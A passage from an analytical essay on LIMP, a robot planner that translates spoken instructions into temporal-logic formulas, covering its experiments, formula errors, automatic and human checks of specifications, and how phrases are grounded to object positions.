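4. Each skill makes its own proposition true.
5. So a robot that carries out the plan satisfies the formula.

The first two steps are standard results about automata. The third is a geometric check, which is only as accurate as the object positions in the map. The fourth assumes that the skill succeeds. In the pseudocode, when the planner reaches a skill, it adds the skill to the plan and moves the automaton to the next state without checking whether the gripper is holding anything. If the robot fails to grasp the object, the plan still continues from state 2 as though B were true, and the robot goes to the whiteboard without it.

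Quartey's 2026 dissertation therefore describes such a plan as correct only relative to its specification, grounding and action model. In the argument above, the specification is the formula, the grounding supplies the positions in step 3, and the action model is step 4. The argument doesn't test any of them. If GPT-4 had left out ¬D, LIMP could have planned a route that ended right beside the other robot, and that plan would also have been correct by construction.

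The dissertation is more cautious than the paper in other places too. The paper says the robot "is guaranteed to be facing the object" when it begins to grasp, while the dissertation says only that the planner computes angles that orient the robot towards its target. The paper also says that instructions may be arbitrarily complex and ambiguous. The dissertation adds that success on a given instruction depends on the translation and grounding models. The method is the same in both documents, so these changes correct the claims.

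I think the qualified version is still useful. There is no comparable argument for a list of skills from SayCan, because nothing connects the list to a statement of what the robot must avoid. With LIMP, if a plan violates the instruction, the cause must be a wrong formula, a wrong position, a failed skill or a bug in the code, and someone can check for each separately.

### The experiment

Quartey and colleagues tested LIMP with GPT-4-0613, a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. Much stronger models have replaced it, so the results show what LIMP could do with the models of that time. The team asked the model three times for each instruction and used the most frequent answer. Nobody corrected the formulas before planning.

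The test used 150 instructions in five real environments. They came in five sets:

- 24 with detailed object descriptions, such as "put the brown multigrain chip bag in the woven basket".
- 25 in complex language, which often leave something for the robot to work out or ask for several objects at once.
- 25 simple moves, such as "Move the soda can to the box".
- 37 with complex temporal structure, taken from the work on Lang2LTL, such as "visit counter at least six times".
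- 39 complex spatiotemporal instructions, which combine ordering and prohibitions with spatial descriptions. One asks for the same two-stop trip three times, avoiding the fridge only on the second.

Quartey and colleagues wrote the last set themselves and took the others from earlier work.

The evaluation compared LIMP with two baselines, Code as Policies and NLMap-SayCan, a version of SayCan that looks up objects in a map searchable by description. Both baselines used the same language model and worked examples as LIMP, along with its referent descriptors, object grounding, FMT* planner and skills. This set-up is generous to the baselines, because LIMP can't outperform them merely by having a better object detector.

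The main measure was planning success, the share of instructions whose plan met every spatial and temporal constraint. Temporal alignment was the share whose sequence of subgoals matched what the person intended. The table gives planning success, with temporal alignment in brackets.

| Instructions | LIMP | NLMap-SayCan | Code as Policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed objects (24) | 79% (88%) | 75% (88%) | 46% (58%) |
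| Complex language (25) | 76% (80%) | 96% (96%) | 68% (68%) |
| Simple moves (25) | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) |
| Temporal (37) | 65% (76%) | 35% (32%) | 38% (35%) |
| Spatiotemporal (39) | 79% (92%) | 38% (41%) | 38% (38%) |

The percentages correspond to 31 successful plans for LIMP and 15 for each baseline on the spatiotemporal set, and to 24 for LIMP and 13 and 14 for the baselines on the temporal set. All the systems scored the same on the simple moves, and LIMP and NLMap-SayCan differed by only one plan on the detailed objects. LIMP's advantage over NLMap-SayCan therefore comes almost entirely from the two sets with complicated ordering and prohibitions.

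LIMP produced fewer successful plans than NLMap-SayCan on complex language, 19 against 24. Quartey and colleagues attribute this to instructions with implicit details, such as a request from someone who likes fruit for "something I would like". They argue that NLMap-SayCan is better suited to inferring which fruits might suit the person, and that LIMP's translation method isn't designed for this.

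That is probably only part of the explanation. Both systems used the same language model, and both prompts allowed it to add plausible objects. Only about a third of the 25 instructions leave the choice of object open. Around half ask for several errands at once, such as moving a soda, a sponge and a water bottle to a table. That example takes twelve short lines as a list, but twelve nested "eventually" operators in LIMP's usual format, where one misplaced bracket can change the task. LIMP's score on this set also rose from 68% to 76% when the first prompt contained similar examples of translation into LTL instead of random ones. These examples may have helped the model structure its formulas, since they are unlikely to help it choose objects.

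### What made the difference?

LIMP differs from the baselines in several ways, so the 41-point gap on the spatiotemporal set doesn't show which differences mattered. Quartey and colleagues also tested two reduced versions of LIMP, one that used random examples in the first prompt and a single-stage version that skipped the first prompt and wrote the final formula directly.

The next table adds a measure of how well each system identified the things to avoid. It is the word error rate, which researchers borrowed from speech recognition:

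WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N is the number of words in the correct answer. A lower rate is better. If the correct answer is "white table" and the system produces "table", the rate is 1/2.

| System | Avoidance error | Success, temporal | Success, spatiotemporal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code as Policies | 0.24 | 38% | 38% |
| NLMap-SayCan | 0.12 | 35% | 38% |
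| LIMP, single stage | 0.11 | 62% | 62% |
| LIMP, random examples | 0.11 | 57% | 72% |
| LIMP, similar examples | 0.04 | 65% | 79% |

The single-stage version of LIMP is the fairest comparison with the baselines, because the full version's first prompt draws on extra examples from a separate dataset. The prompts that Quartey and colleagues print for the baselines and for LIMP's second stage use the same five worked instructions, none of which tells the robot to avoid anything. Without the extra examples, LIMP still reached 62% on both sets, against 35% to 38% for the baselines, so those examples can't explain most of the gap.

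The single-stage version of LIMP identified the things to avoid about as well as NLMap-SayCan, with error rates of 0.11 and 0.12, yet it produced 24 successful spatiotemporal plans to NLMap-SayCan's 15. Better reading of the prohibitions therefore can't explain the gap either. A likelier cause is that LIMP marks forbidden objects on its map as areas the robot can't enter. Quartey and colleagues describe the baselines as looking up the positions of objects and using FMT* to find paths to them, and they don't mention giving the baselines the map of forbidden areas.

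This limitation is especially clear in the Code as Policies prompt. Its examples list places to visit, objects to pick up and places to put them down, but not things to avoid. The program moves the robot by calling near(referent), which takes only a destination. The original Code as Policies could do arithmetic with positions, so it could in principle write its own detour, but this version had little opportunity to do so.

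About half of the 39 spatiotemporal instructions contain a prohibition, so a system that ignored every prohibition but did everything else perfectly would score about 50%. The baselines' 38% is roughly what we would expect if they handled ordinary errands fairly well but almost never handled prohibitions. This is an inference from the list of instructions, because the paper doesn't report separate results for instructions with prohibitions.

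A useful further test would give the baselines a function such as near(television, avoid=[tree]) and connect it to the same map. If their scores rose to LIMP's level, the link between prohibitions and the motion planner would explain LIMP's advantage, and temporal logic would be one of several ways to provide that link. The formula would still be better for verification because it states the requirement separately from the plan, so someone can check one against the other. A program with an "avoid" argument is itself the only record of what the robot was supposed to do.

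The first prompt accounts for the rest of LIMP's score. On the spatiotemporal set, it raised success from 62% to 79%, but avoidance error fell sharply only with similar examples. On the temporal set, it added only one successful plan out of 37, and with random examples the score fell.

### Problems with the scores

On the spatiotemporal set, LIMP got the order right for 36 of the 39 instructions (92%) but produced successful plans for only 79%. At least five of the correctly ordered plans therefore failed for another reason, possibly a wrong object, a missing prohibition or a wrong position. Quartey and colleagues name misclassification by the object detector as the main source of error in grounding, but they don't say how many of the failed plans it caused.

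Over all 150 instructions, however, translation was the bigger problem. The percentages imply that 32 of LIMP's plans failed, and in about 20 of those the order of the subgoals was already wrong. A newer language model might prevent many of these translation failures, but it would do less for the dozen or so plans that had the right order and failed anyway.

The two measures are also inconsistent. Quartey and colleagues say that a high rate of planning success requires temporal alignment, and a plan with the wrong sequence is unlikely to satisfy every temporal constraint. But on the temporal set, both baselines have more successful plans than aligned ones (35% against 32% for NLMap-SayCan, and 38% against 35% for Code as Policies). For each baseline, then, at least one plan counted as a success although its subgoals didn't match the person's intention.

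Impossible instructions might explain this. The temporal set includes "Go to the counter, but never visit the counter" and another instruction that requires visiting a desk exactly once and at least twice. In the Lang2LTL experiments, the planner got credit for aborting on such instructions. If a similar rule applied here, a system could succeed by producing no plan, leaving no sequence to align. Without such a rule, no system could have scored 100% on this set. The paper doesn't explain how it scored these cases or who judged the plans. The discrepancy is only one instruction per baseline, far too small to affect the comparison with LIMP, but it shows that the published definitions don't fully describe the scoring.

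A larger problem is that the headline figure measures only planning success. The abstract says that LIMP "achieves 79% success rate on complex spatiotemporal instructions", which a reader could easily take to mean that the robot completed 79% of the tasks. Neither version of the paper gives a success rate for physical execution, nor does the dissertation's chapter on LIMP. The website has three demonstrations, each with one video of the planning and one of the robot carrying out the plan at normal speed. These chosen videos show that the whole system can work, but not how often it does.

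SayCan's drop from 81% for plans to 60% for executions in the real kitchen suggests that the gap between planning and execution success could be large. The plush toy task needs two successful drives, a grasp and a release. If each worked 95% of the time, independently of the others, all four would work about 81% of the time. With a planning success rate of 79%, the overall success rate would be about 64%. The 95% is an invented figure, and the real rate for grasping an unfamiliar object may well be lower.

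The robot couldn't carry out some of the test instructions even with a good plan, because it can only approach, pick up and release objects. The set with detailed objects includes using a vacuum cleaner, filling a teapot with coke and filling a bottle with lemon juice. The robot can bring the coke to the teapot but can't pour it.

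## Does the formula say what the person meant, and can the person tell?

A robot can satisfy LIMP's formula for the plush toy and still drive right past the other robot while carrying the toy, even though the formula contains ¬D, "not near the other robot", which appears to express the warning to watch out.

### A run that satisfies the wrong formula

The formula is

F(A ∧ F(B ∧ F(C ∧ ¬D ∧ F E))).

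A means that the robot is near the toy, B that it picks the toy up, C that it is near the whiteboard, D that it is near the other robot, and E that it puts the toy down at the whiteboard. Suppose the robot collects the toy, passes close to the other robot, pulls clear, reaches the whiteboard and puts the toy down. The trace is

{A}, {A, B}, {D}, {C}, {C, E}.

To check the trace, we look for a step that satisfies each nested part in turn. A holds at step 1, B at step 2, C without D at step 4, and E at step 5. This is enough to satisfy the formula, which places no condition on step 3, when the robot was exactly where the person had told it not to go. The task automaton also accepts the trace. It starts in state 4 and moves through 3, 2, 2 and 1 to 0, which means the task is complete.

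¬D stands next to C, so it applies only at the moment the robot counts as having arrived at the whiteboard. GPT-4's first draft already made this mistake by attaching "not robot" to the whiteboard.

An "until" fixes this. The following formula forbids D from the moment the robot picks up the toy to the moment it reaches the whiteboard:

F(A ∧ F(B ∧ ((¬D) U (C ∧ ¬D ∧ F E)))).

A stricter formula forbids D during the whole job:

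F(A ∧ F(B ∧ F(C ∧ F E))) ∧ ((¬D) U (E ∧ ¬D)).

This version relies on the robot being unable to put the toy down before picking it up. Both formulas are co-safe, so LIMP's planner could use either. The table compares them with the original on four runs.

| What the robot does | LIMP's formula | No D while carrying | No D during the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays clear of the other robot throughout | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |
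| Passes the other robot on the way to the toy | Satisfied | Satisfied | Not satisfied |
| Passes the other robot while carrying the toy | Satisfied | Not satisfied | Not satisfied |
| Stops beside both the whiteboard and the other robot, and puts the toy down there | Not satisfied | Not satisfied | Not satisfied |

Someone worried about a collision probably wants the version in the last column, while someone worried that the toy will get caught in the other robot's wheels may only care about what happens while the robot is carrying it. Probably nobody would want LIMP's version, which lets the robot pass at any distance as long as it doesn't stop there.

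The two corrected formulas also differ in whether the robot can recover from a lapse. If it goes near the other robot before making the delivery, it permanently violates the strictest formula. It can still satisfy the carrying formula, because the "until" sits inside an "eventually". The robot could go back, pick the toy up again and carry it past the other robot at a safe distance.

LIMP's robot might actually take the bad route. Judging from the pseudocode that Quartey and colleagues published, their map-marking rule leaves points near the other robot neutral on the way to the whiteboard, so ¬D only removes part of the goal area. The working system may be stricter. With either corrected formula, the rule would mark the points near the other robot as forbidden.

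A stricter planner would protect the other robot, but the specification would still be wrong. A runtime monitor built from LIMP's formula would report success on the run in the third row, and a person who checked the plan against the formula would find no error.

### What automatic checks can find

Some bad formulas are easy to detect without asking anybody. The most useful test is satisfiability: a program builds the formula's automaton and searches for any trace that it accepts. If there is none, the formula contradicts itself. LIMP's test set includes the instruction "Go to the counter, but never visit the counter". With c for "at the counter", this is

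F c ∧ G ¬c,

which no trace satisfies. The checker can't tell whether the person misspoke or the model mistranslated, but it can stop the robot from setting off.

A second pair of test instructions is less straightforward. One of them tells the robot to stay away from a wooden desk until it has been to the bookshelf, and away from the bookshelf until it has been to the desk. Write d for the desk and b for the bookshelf. With the standard "until", the translation is

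((¬d) U b) ∧ ((¬b) U d).

The first half requires the robot to reach the bookshelf no later than the desk, and the second half requires it to reach the desk no later than the bookshelf. The robot can satisfy both only by reaching the two places in the same step. In LIMP, "near" means within a chosen radius, so if the desk and the bookshelf are close together, the robot could drive to a spot near both. If they are at opposite ends of the room, the task is impossible. A checker that has only the formula will still report it as satisfiable. To find the conflict, it needs the map or an added condition, G ¬(d ∧ b).

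Logicians write the weaker, everyday "until", which doesn't promise that the awaited event will happen, as W:

φ W ψ = (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ.

If we replace both U's with W's, the robot can comply by visiting neither place, for example by never moving. The same sentence can therefore describe an impossible task, a task with one peculiar solution, or a task the robot can complete by doing nothing. A program can determine which of these a formula describes, but not which one the person wanted. The person probably wanted none of them, because the instruction looks like a deliberate test of contradictions.

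Repetition can go wrong without producing any contradiction. Another test instruction is "visit counter at least six times". A model that follows the nested pattern in LIMP's worked examples might write

F(c ∧ F(c ∧ F(c ∧ …))),

with six copies of c. But "eventually" includes the present step, so F(c ∧ F c) means exactly the same as F c, and a single visit satisfies all six copies. Two separate visits require the robot to leave in between:

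F(c ∧ F(¬c ∧ F c)).

A program can give a strong hint that the nested formula doesn't require six separate visits. If it reduces the formula to its smallest automaton, it gets two states, whereas six separate visits need twelve. An engineer who expected the automaton to count visits would notice the difference, but a user who saw six subgoals on a screen probably wouldn't.

All these checks compare a formula with itself or with a map. LIMP's plush toy formula passes them because it has a satisfying trace, it is co-safe, and the map allows a route. None of the checks compares the formula with what the person meant, so they can't detect that ¬D is in the wrong place.

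Another approach is to ask the language model several times and see whether the answers agree. LIMP takes the most frequent of three answers, and the robot planner SELP also relies on agreement among sampled formulas. Ideally, the formulas should be compared by meaning, since F(c ∧ F c) and F c look different but accept the same traces. A program can check whether two formulas φ and ψ are equivalent by testing that neither φ ∧ ¬ψ nor ψ ∧ ¬φ is satisfiable.

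Agreement between samples is good at removing occasional slips, such as a misplaced bracket in one answer out of three, but much less useful against a misreading that the model makes every time. If the model always attaches ¬D to the whiteboard, every sample will have the same wrong formula. Disagreement is more informative, because it identifies the instructions that the robot should ask the person about before it acts. Conformal prediction can turn a model's uncertainty into a statistical guarantee, under assumptions about which instructions people give.

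### How well do language models translate instructions?

Translation accuracy figures depend on whether the test checked for valid syntax or correct meaning. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) report results relevant to both in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 English plans from PlanBench, a benchmark for planning with language models, and asked whether each plan was valid.

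In the formal version of the test, the language model wrote an LTL formula for the goal and a Kripke structure, which is a graph of the possible states and the moves between them, with each state labeled with the facts that hold in it. NuSMV, a model checker, then determined whether the plan reached the goal. In the direct version, the language model judged this itself.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
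| Formal output that NuSMV couldn't use | 34.6% | 6.9% |
| Correct verdicts, leaving out unusable output | 52.1% | 95.9% |
| Correct verdicts, counting unusable output as wrong | 34% | 89% |
| Correct verdicts when the model judged directly | 80.4% | 99.6% |

The third row is the product of the first two. GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4o, and newer models may well do better still. Ramani and colleagues ran GPT-5 at low reasoning effort, so the table probably understates what it could do.

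About one in fifteen of GPT-5's formal outputs was unusable, and the formal route was less accurate than asking GPT-5 directly. Ramani and colleagues rightly argue that a direct verdict carries no formal guarantee, but NuSMV's guarantee covers only the Kripke structure and the formula, both of which the language model wrote. They found cases in which the model GPT-5 wrote passed verification without fully reflecting the intent of the original plan. The formal route is valuable because a person can examine what GPT-5 wrote and find such cases.

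The 95.9% also doesn't measure correct translation, because there are only two possible verdicts and a wrong Kripke structure can easily produce the right one. The formulas were simple too. The goal took the form F(goal), "these facts eventually hold", with nothing prohibited along the way, so a model could do very well on this test and still put ¬D in the wrong place.

Translation appears to be a greater problem when instructions include deadlines and conditions. Li and Zhao (2025), in *T³ Planner*, reran AutoTAMP, an earlier system that translates instructions into signal temporal logic (STL) and plans from the result. Using GPT-4o, they found that most of its failures came from the translation. Their own system has language models propose a trajectory, checks it against an STL formula and has the models try again if it fails. They report success rates 30–40% higher than AutoTAMP's. With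 the strongest models, their system succeeded over 97% of the time in a puzzle with keys and locked doors.

However, the test gave their planner an STL formula for each instruction, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had generated and people had checked by hand. AutoTAMP had to write its own formulas. The experiment therefore shows how well a planner can do once someone has verified its specification, but it provides little evidence about how to get a correct one.

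Zuzuárregui and Carpin (2026), in *As You Wish*, tried to remove the human check altogether. Their system plans missions for farm robots, such as driving to certain trees and taking temperature readings. It works like this:

1. One language model writes the mission as a structured file.
2. A second, working separately, writes an LTL formula from the same English request.
3. Spot, a program for handling temporal logic, generates sample runs that satisfy the formula.
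4. A third language model, the arbiter, compares the sample runs with the request and accepts or rejects them.
5. SPIN, a model checker, tests whether the mission satisfies the formula.

If the arbiter rejects the runs, the second model tries again. If SPIN finds a violation, the system attributes it to the mission, and the first model tries again. The design relies on two models being unlikely to make the same mistake when neither can see the other's output.

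The more the two writers differ, the less likely they are to make the same mistake. In the experiments, both were Claude Sonnet 4, so they may well misread a sentence in the same way. Only the arbiter, GPT-5, came from another company. Zuzuárregui and Carpin did find that letting the writers exchange even trivial information biased the results, so the writers shared only the number of tasks each had counted.

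Of 70 attempts, five for each of 14 missions, 63 succeeded, meaning that the three models agreed, SPIN verified the mission and the result satisfied the user's intent. One mission with nested conditions succeeded in all five attempts when the request gave explicit numbers, but in only two of five when it used vague words such as "low". With five attempts per mission, these success rates are rough.

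The system did resolve some ambiguity on its own. One request asked for "2 CO2 readings of two trees next to each other", which could mean two readings at each tree, one at each, or two between the trees. The arbiter rejected the first formula, and the second model changed its interpretation. But the arbiter had only the written request and the same background files, so it could judge which interpretation was most natural but could not find out which one the person meant.

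In another case, a farmer estimated the length of his field and asked for a 300-foot row of seeds. The field measured roughly 285 by 275 feet, so a robot that planted the row as requested would have driven off the end. The language model had the field's dimensions. This seems to be the mission listed as "Plant 300', skip, plant", which scored five successes out of five.

The formula may have translated the farmer's words perfectly, but he almost certainly meant "plant a full row" and got the number wrong. Zuzuárregui and Carpin conclude that such systems also need to check constraints that apply to every mission. They restrict their formulas to co-safe LTL, which cannot express "always stay inside the field", but the "until" formula inside U (finished ∧ inside) would work just as well here.

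Mismatches between instructions and specifications also occur outside translation into temporal logic. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of failed attempts by OpenRUA, a system that writes robot programs. In about a quarter of the failures, the success condition was either missing from the instruction or contradicted it. In some of those attempts, the robot may have followed the instruction as written and still failed.

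### LIMP's dialogue with the user

If only the person knows what they meant, the obvious solution is to ask them. LIMP has an optional dialogue for this, but the team left it out of the main experiment. Quartey says the system exposes the robot's interpretation for inspection, and most of that inspection would happen in the dialogue.

In the first part, the user sees a list of the objects in the formula and checks whether it matches what they intended. This is a good check for a missing object. If the translation had left out the other robot completely, a user would have a fair chance of noticing.

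The second part lists the subgoals. For each change of state on the chosen path through the automaton, LIMP prints the logical condition and an English version of it. If the user answers "no" to either question, they can type a correction, which LIMP adds to a new prompt for the language model.

Fixed rules translate the formula into English by replacing each symbol with a set phrase. The text is stilted, but this is a sensible choice because the rules can only describe what is in the formula. A language model might instead repeat "watch out for the robot" from the original request, which would reassure the user without telling them anything about the formula.

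The example in Quartey and colleagues' paper uses a simpler instruction, which doesn't mention the other robot. In the first subgoal, the robot is near the toy and has not picked it up. In the second, it has picked up the toy and is not near the whiteboard. This might well puzzle a user, who never said that the robot must not be near the whiteboard when it picks up the toy. The condition is there because LIMP moves through the automaton one state at a time.

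Applying the same rules to the full plush toy formula gives a third subgoal along these lines: "I should be near the whiteboard, not be near the robot in front of the toy, and not have released the toy." This accurately describes the condition, and I suspect most people would approve it because it mentions the robot and says "not near". To see the problem, the user has to realise that the sentence describes only one moment and that no other sentence restricts the journey. They also have to distinguish the one "not" that comes from their own request from the several that come from the automaton.

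Quartey and colleagues report that corrections through the dialogue raised planning success within a few turns, though they show this in a chart and don't give the figures in the text. The result is encouraging because it means the language model can use a correction. About 20 of LIMP's 150 plans failed with their subgoals already in the wrong order, the kind of error that a list of subgoals shows most clearly.

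But somebody has to notice a mistake before it can be corrected. The paper doesn't describe a study in which ordinary users had to tell right formulas from wrong ones. Whether non-experts can do this matters because Quartey and colleagues write that the English version reduces the need for experts.

### Can people check a specification?

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this directly in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*. They first searched the literature and found 25 papers claiming that temporal logic made a system interpretable or explainable, none of which had tested the claim on people other than the authors.

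They then recruited 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, to judge specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding the red players, who didn't move. Each participant saw 30 starting positions, each with a specification in signal temporal logic, and chose one of three answers:

- The specification is valid: every plan that satisfies it wins the game.
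- It is invalid because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid because some plan satisfies it and still allows blue to lose.

This is very close to the question about the plush toy. LIMP's formula belongs in the third category because it allows both good and bad runs.

On average, participants got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants had an incentive to do better, since they earned 67 cents for each correct answer and the best performer won an extra $25.

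Participants were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that they may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. A user who checked LIMP's formula for the plush toy this way would picture the robot steering around the toy's neighbour, see that this satisfies the formula, and approve it without checking whether it also allows behaviour they don't want.

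Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as decision trees and some as indented English text with every symbol spelled out. They tended to prefer the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. This casts doubt on how much LIMP's fixed translation, which is quite similar, helps people check a specification. It also suggests that the main difficulty is thinking of a bad run that the specification permits, rather than reading unfamiliar symbols.

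Experience with formal methods helped a little, but experienced participants' scores still varied widely. These participants were also very confident, and equally so whether they were right or wrong. Across the whole group, confidence differed only slightly between right and wrong answers, so asking a person "Are you sure?" would give a robot almost no information about whether the answer is right.

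There are good reasons not to apply the 45% to home robots. The participants were new to the game and judged somebody else's goal, whereas a user checking a robot's plan knows what they asked for. Choosing among three answers was also harder than answering yes or no. Siu and colleagues decline to predict practical use from their result. But their specifications were shorter than most mobile robots would need, which may have made the experiment easier than practice.

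People with training do better on narrower questions. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the study in *Little Tricky Logic* after two of them attended a talk on robot planning in which the speaker made a mistake while explaining LTL. Neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. Over two years, they tested 158 students and 29 researchers on translating formulas into English, translating English into formulas, and deciding whether a trace satisfies a formula.

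Writing formulas from English was the most common source of errors. Siu and colleagues, summarising the same study, report that participants misunderstood "eventually" and "until" and left out temporal operators or added them by accident, but generally did well at translating formulas into English. Language models now write the formulas, which people found hardest, and people read them, which sounds like a good division of labour.

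Siu and colleagues asked about every run that satisfies a specification, while Greenman and colleagues asked about one run at a time, so the two studies disagree less than they seem to about how well people read formulas. A student can correctly paraphrase F(C ∧ ¬D) as "at some point, near the whiteboard and not near the robot" without noticing which runs it allows. When Siu and colleagues reanalysed the earlier study's data, they found that its participants had judged single runs more accurately than their own participants had judged specifications. Some of this gap must come from the participants' training and from having two possible answers instead of three. Even in the easier single-run task, participants found mismatches harder to recognise than matches.

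Familiar names can also mislead. Siu and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which Vinter tested computer scientists trained in Z, another specification language. When a specification referred to things in the real world, the participants tended to reason informally about those things. Someone reading a formula that contains near[robot] can easily make the same mistake, thinking about how a sensible machine would behave around another robot instead of what the formula requires.

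Training people to check more actively doesn't seem to be a quick remedy. *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, a follow-up by Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), used active learning, a standard teaching method in which people work through problems instead of only reading about them. According to its subtitle, validation stayed tricky "Even When Showing Your Work".

### Giving people an easier question

VeriPlan, which Lee, Porfirio and colleagues presented at the CHI conference in 2025, is partly a response to this problem. It is a planning tool for non-experts that combines language models with formal verification. As Ramani and colleagues note, it relies on templates, and its developers evaluated it in user studies.

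Templates have a clear advantage here because an expert can check the logical structure once, and the user only has to fill in the blanks. With a template such as "stay away from ___ from ___ until ___", somebody would have to decide when the robot should start staying away and when it can stop. LIMP's formula went wrong because nobody made that decision. The drawback, which structured English also had fifteen years earlier, is that people sometimes want things that no template covers. A request with two conditions and a change of mind, like several in LIMP's test set, could be hard to fit into a template.

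User studies are the right kind of evidence, but the crucial experiment must include wrong specifications. Given the confidence of participants in the capture-the-flag study, we would expect that people can find a tool clear and pleasant to use and still approve a bad rule. I want to know how often users reject a specification that allows something they asked the robot not to do.

Examples may help people spot a mistake better than any rewording of the formula. *STL Debugger*, a tool described in *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), lets users write a formula, see examples of what it means, and revise it when the examples don't match their intention. The researchers used it while formalising dangerous driving situations from a road-safety standard, and found it useful for their own formulas even though they have backgrounds in logic.

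Siu and colleagues also suggest exploring two ideas that their experiment didn't test. One is to show example runs alongside a specification. The other is to ask people which of several specifications is right instead of whether a particular one is. That should weaken the tendency to say yes, because there is no single proposal to approve.

Zuzuárregui and Carpin's system can show sample runs to a person instead of the arbiter, but a handful of ordinary runs may not reveal an error in the formula. For the plush toy, a run in which the robot happened to stay clear of its neighbour would make the faulty formula look correct. To spot the error, the person needs to see a run that the formula accepts but they would reject, and random sampling might not produce one.

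A program can search for such an example if it has a second candidate formula to compare. Let φ be LIMP's formula and ψ the version that forbids D while the robot carries the toy. Any trace that satisfies φ ∧ ¬ψ is a run that φ allows and ψ forbids. The second candidate could come from another sample of the language model, or from a rule that applies each prohibition over a longer stretch of the task. The robot could then ask in plain words: "I pick up the toy, pass close to the other robot, and then put the toy down at the whiteboard. Is that all right?"

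The user can answer without knowing any logic or imagining every possible run, because they only have to judge a single run on which φ and ψ differ. If they say no, the program can discard φ. If they say yes, they may have meant something narrower than ψ, and the robot can keep the shorter route. The method depends on having the right alternative among the candidates, so it can still miss a misreading that nobody thought to generate. Users would also tire of answering ten such questions before the robot fetched a toy.

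## Do the words refer to the right objects, and does the map stay true?

Suppose the user has corrected LIMP's formula for the plush toy so that it forbids the robot to go near the other robot at any point during the job. The formula still contains expressions such as whiteboard::isinfrontof(green_plush_toy). Before LIMP can plan a route, it has to find the objects these expressions describe and record where they are. If it picks the wrong whiteboard, the robot will deliver the toy to the wrong place even though the plan satisfies the formula.

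### From a phrase to a position

LIMP looks for the objects first and deals with the spatial relations afterwards. For each noun, such as "whiteboard", it goes through these steps:

1. OWL-ViT, a detector that accepts written descriptions, searches the stored images and draws a box around everything that seems to match.
2. SAM, the Segment Anything Model, turns each box into a mask, which is the set of pixels that belong to the object.
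3. LIMP uses the depth readings to project the masked pixels into its three-dimensional map.
4. If the descriptor includes a spatial relation, LIMP discards the candidates that don't satisfy it.

Quartey writes the projection in step 3 as two equations:

p_C = D(u, v) · K⁻¹ · (u, v, 1)

p_W = R · p_C + t

Here (u, v) is a pixel, D(u, v) is its depth, and K is a matrix containing the camera's focal length and image centre. The first equation gives the point's position relative to the camera. The second converts this to map coordinates using the camera's orientation R and position t when it took the picture.

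Suppose a camera has a focal length of 600 pixels and an image centre at (320, 240). The middle of the toy appears at pixel (470, 240), with a depth of 4 metres. Its sideways offset is 4 × (470 − 320) / 600 = 1 metre, so the toy is four metres ahead of the camera, one metre to the right and at the same height. If the camera was at (0, 4, 1) and facing along the map's x-axis, with y pointing left and z pointing up, the toy is at (4, 3, 1).

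When LIMP compares objects, it reduces each one to a single point, the projection of the pixel at the centre of its mask. This can misplace objects with holes. The centre of a chair's mask may fall on a gap in the backrest, where the camera measures the depth of the wall behind. If the wall is two metres further back, LIMP will record the chair two metres too far away.

The next table gives LIMP's rules for the eight relations. Object a has coordinates (x_a, y_a, z_a), and τ is a threshold in metres that can vary by relation.

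| Relation | Rule |
|---|---|
| a is in front of b | x_a is less than x_b by more than τ |
| a is behind b | x_a exceeds x_b by at least τ |
| a is left of b | y_a exceeds y_b by at least τ |
| a is right of b | y_a is less than y_b by more than τ |
| a is above b | z_a exceeds z_b by at least τ |
| a is below b | z_a is less than z_b by more than τ |
| a is next to b | The distance from a to b is less than τ |
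| a is between b and c | a is within τ of the line segment from b to c |

Let W be the set of positions of all the detected whiteboards, and G the same for the plush toys. LIMP compares every whiteboard with every toy and keeps the set

S = {w ∈ W : isinfrontof(w, g) is true for at least one g ∈ G}.

"At least one" can allow the wrong action if there are two green plush toys. The person asked the robot to bring the toy to the whiteboard in front of that same toy. LIMP's formula repeats the description instead of specifying a particular toy, so the robot could satisfy it by taking one toy to the whiteboard in front of the other.

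### Which whiteboard is in front of the toy?

Even with one toy, the answer depends on settings that don't appear in the formula. If the toy is at (4.0, 3.0), ignoring height, whiteboard A is at (3.2, 1.0) and whiteboard B is at (2.5, 3.6), then A's x-coordinate is 0.8 metres less than the toy's and B's is 1.5 metres less.

| Direction of the map's x-axis | Threshold τ | Whiteboards "in front of" the toy |
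|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 m | A and B |
| Original | 1.0 m | B |
| Original | 2.0 m | Neither |
| Quarter turn to the left | 0.5 m | A |
| Quarter turn to the left | 1.0 m | A |
| Half turn | 0.5 m | Neither |

After the axes make a quarter turn to the left, the new x-coordinate is the old y-coordinate, so A is 2 metres in front of the toy and B is 0.6 metres behind it. With a threshold of one metre, this turn switches the destination from B to A, although no object has moved and the formula is the same.

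In the first row, both whiteboards pass. LIMP's pseudocode marks goal points around every matching object, so the robot could end up at either one. The rule ignores sideways distance, so a whiteboard at (−20, 15), probably in another room, also counts as "in front of" the toy.

Quartey and colleagues describe the relations as judged from the perspective of the map's origin, but they depend on the direction of the map's axes, not on where its origin is. If the origin moves two metres without turning, every x-coordinate changes by the same amount and the differences stay the same. Mapping software often sets the axes from the direction the robot was facing when it started, so the meaning of "in front of" could change with the robot's starting direction.

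People use phrases like "in front of the toy" in more than one way. In a relative frame of reference, the phrase means between the toy and a viewer. In an intrinsic frame, it means on the side the toy faces, which is a natural reading for a plush animal with a nose. LIMP can't use the intrinsic reading because it stores the toy as a point, which has no front. Quartey and colleagues justify the relative frame by citing research that it is dominant in English. But the viewer is normally the speaker or the listener, who may not be standing at the map's origin.

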